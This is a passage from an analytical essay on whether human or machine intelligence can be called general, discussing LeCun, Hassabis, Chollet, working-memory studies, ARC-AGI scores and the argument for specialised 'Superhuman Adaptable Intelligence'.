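If LeCun is right, this is a learnable task that suits an ordinary machine better than a brain, but this is a prediction, not an experimental result. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory reported that ferrets could see with the part of the cortex that normally processes sound when surgery soon after birth had redirected the fibres from their eyes to it. The brain can evidently use visual signals that arrive in an unusual place. But the redirected fibres kept much of their spatial order, so the experiment does not test LeCun's prediction.

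### Time, memory and data

Hassabis's claim also fails if we take it literally, because Putnam's argument applies to a brain that is approximately a Turing machine, however much time, memory and data it has.

The claim is true if the data can include instructions. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any program written down for her, and in this sense she can acquire any computable skill. But a laptop with enough memory can do the same, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. The hard part of learning is finding the program, preferably from a few examples and within a lifetime. Learners differ mainly in how well they cope with limits on time, memory and data, and Hassabis's condition removes those limits.

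Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make a similar reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny that they have confused two kinds of intelligence, because in their view people have neither. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing complete, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They support this with the size of the space of functions, which has the same weakness as LeCun's count. Their point about finite resources doesn't depend on the count.

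Chess illustrates how much the resources matter. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before each move and needs 1,000 simple operations for each position. A person who did one operation per second with pen and paper, without sleeping, would take about 317 years to make one move. She would play as well as the program without having to understand chess.

There is still a case for letting people use pen and paper. Turing based his machine on a person calculating this way, and scientists and engineers have done most of their work with written notes. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* holds that humans with computers, or in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, although institutions have blind spots of their own. But a fair comparison would give people and machines the same tools, or give tools to neither. With tools,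 an AI system that plays chess poorly may be able to write a strong chess program and then consult it.

### Four items and ten bits a second

Experiments on memory and attention give better evidence of human limits than the count of functions does. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In an influential 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four items.

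Graeme Halford and colleagues showed in 2005 how a limit of this size affects reasoning. They asked people to interpret graphs of interacting factors, where the effect of each factor depended on all the others. People were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three. With five, they did no better than chance, even though the graphs stayed in front of them. This is a tiny problem for a computer, since a table with 32 rows can hold any yes-or-no function of five yes-or-no inputs.

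Practice can overcome such a limit, but sometimes only for one kind of material. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1980 on a student who practised remembering strings of digits for about 230 hours. His span rose from seven digits to 79, partly because he treated groups of digits as running times. When the researchers tested him on letters, his span was still about six. This fits LeCun's view that people adapt by specialising, and it also shows how far an ordinary person can adapt.

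People are also slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each character of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the surrounding text makes it easy to guess. Someone who spent every waking hour for 80 years learning one arbitrary table at that rate could cover 33 of LeCun's fibres. By his assumptions, their synapses could store a table for 51, so they would run out of time long before they ran out of memory.

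Yet people can do a lot with very little deliberate computation. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the score was only 3½ to 2½, although the machine examined about 200 million positions per second and Kasparov could consider at most a few. LeCun is right that people are bad at exploring a tree of moves. But the close score also supports Hassabis, because Kasparov had learned which moves he could safely ignore, using a brain that did not evolve for chess.

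### Puzzles for untrained people

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Because every puzzle has its own rule, practice on one gives limited help with the next.

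In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues reported that they had tested 800 of these puzzles on 1,729 people recruited online. On the harder half, people solved 64 per cent on average. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. These results are direct evidence of breadth, since most participants had no special training and saw only a few examples of each rule.

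But Chollet designed the puzzles around ideas that come naturally to people. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers also kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. This selection is part of the reason people can solve every puzzle. The scores show that people quickly learn many new rules based on natural ideas, but they don't show how people would do on a wider sample of simple rules. Chollet's longest-tour example suggests that they would often do badly.

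ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has published these results for AI systems.

| Test | System | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $0.52 per puzzle | 98% |
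| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best score at the release in March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, with the same software as other developers' models | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, with features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The difference between Astra's two scores resembles that between a person who has to remember everything and one who can take notes, so the dispute about pen and paper also applies here. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

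These results make it hard to use ARC-AGI as proof that people have a breadth that machines lack, though in March a reader could have cited its third version for that purpose. The results don't show that Astra learns as people do in general, because the games are still a narrow sample of tasks and developers knew what kind of test to prepare for.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. SAI is measured by how quickly a system learns new skills.

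They argue that calling human intelligence general is circular, because the people who do so define generality by what humans do. They also apply LeCun's point about chess to Carlsen, saying he is good at chess only compared with other people. They add that a useful research goal must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that each of the popular definitions of AGI fails at least one of these criteria.

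| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Fault according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Inconsistent, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in all computable environments | Not feasible with finite resources |
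| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Hard to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

Some of these faults are less serious than they look. Legg and Hutter define a score, and an agent can raise its score without doing well in every environment, so the definition doesn't set an impossible goal. The charge of inconsistency assumes that "general" means "universal", but people ordinarily use the word more loosely, as when they call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every disease.

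SAI has similar problems. To measure how fast a system learns new skills, someone has to choose the skills, and the list of skills keeps growing too. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that they have not defined which tasks count as useful. Their definition also uses human performance as its reference point, which they criticise others for doing. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would, after enough learning, satisfy Hassabis's definition of AGI, so SAI is at least as ambitious a goal as AGI.

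The paper's more substantial argument is that specialised systems will win. One reason it gives is that a system with a fixed amount of energy has almost none for each task if it divides the energy among infinitely many. This assumes that what a system learns for one task is useless for the next. People don't relearn to read for each subject, and Goldblum and colleagues found in their experiments that data from quite different sources share a tendency towards simple patterns. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but reply that tasks can also compete for a network's capacity and make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer.

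They also point out that planning is intractable in the worst case, whereas a specialist can restrict itself to situations whose structure makes planning easier. But a broad system that meets the same situations can use the same structure, as long as it recognises which kind of problem it is facing.

The best example Goldfeder and colleagues give is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind built and trained it for that one job, and in 2021 it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it, unless the system developed specialised parts. That exception matters because many large models already send each input to a small part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as evidence for specialisation, though a user who can ask one about law, chemistry and Portuguese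 would probably call it general.

The paper has a preferred route to SAI as well. Its authors favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and world models that work with compact descriptions instead of individual pixels. They are sceptical of models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token brings another chance of error. LeCun's formula for this is

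P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

where e is the chance of an error per token and n is the number of tokens. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. METR's results suggest that this is wrong for current systems. Suppose that a 12-hour task takes a model 100,000 tokens and that it succeeds half the time. The formula then implies about seven errors per million tokens. It seems more likely that the model makes many more errors but notices and corrects some of them when it runs its code.

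### One broad model or many narrow ones

Specialised and general systems can be compared by their results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary English and within the students' time limit.

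Gemini's result counts against the prediction that specialists always win, at least in mathematics. But DeepMind had given Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so the winner was a broad model with some specialisation. Specialists also still need less computation. A free chess program that runs on a phone can beat any person, using far less computation than a large language model needs to discuss the game.

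Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, go much further than Hassabis in defending generality. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, they argue that AGI has arrived. They hold that general intelligence requires breadth and enough depth, but not perfection, universal ability or similarity to human beings. Because no single person can do everything that people can do, they see no reason to require it of a machine. Their evidence includes a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of conversations.

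Goldfeder and colleagues cite this comment as an example of the confusion the word AGI causes. They may be right about the word, because people judging much the same systems in early 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and that both he and LeCun doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Chen and his co-authors thought such models had already reached it. They asked whether a system has broad abilities now, while Hassabis's standard covers nearly every cognitive task people can do.

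By May, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun still denied that current AI was intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini programme, took a position between them. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Learning from experience is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure, and a test of how quickly one model learns many unrelated jobs would help both sides.
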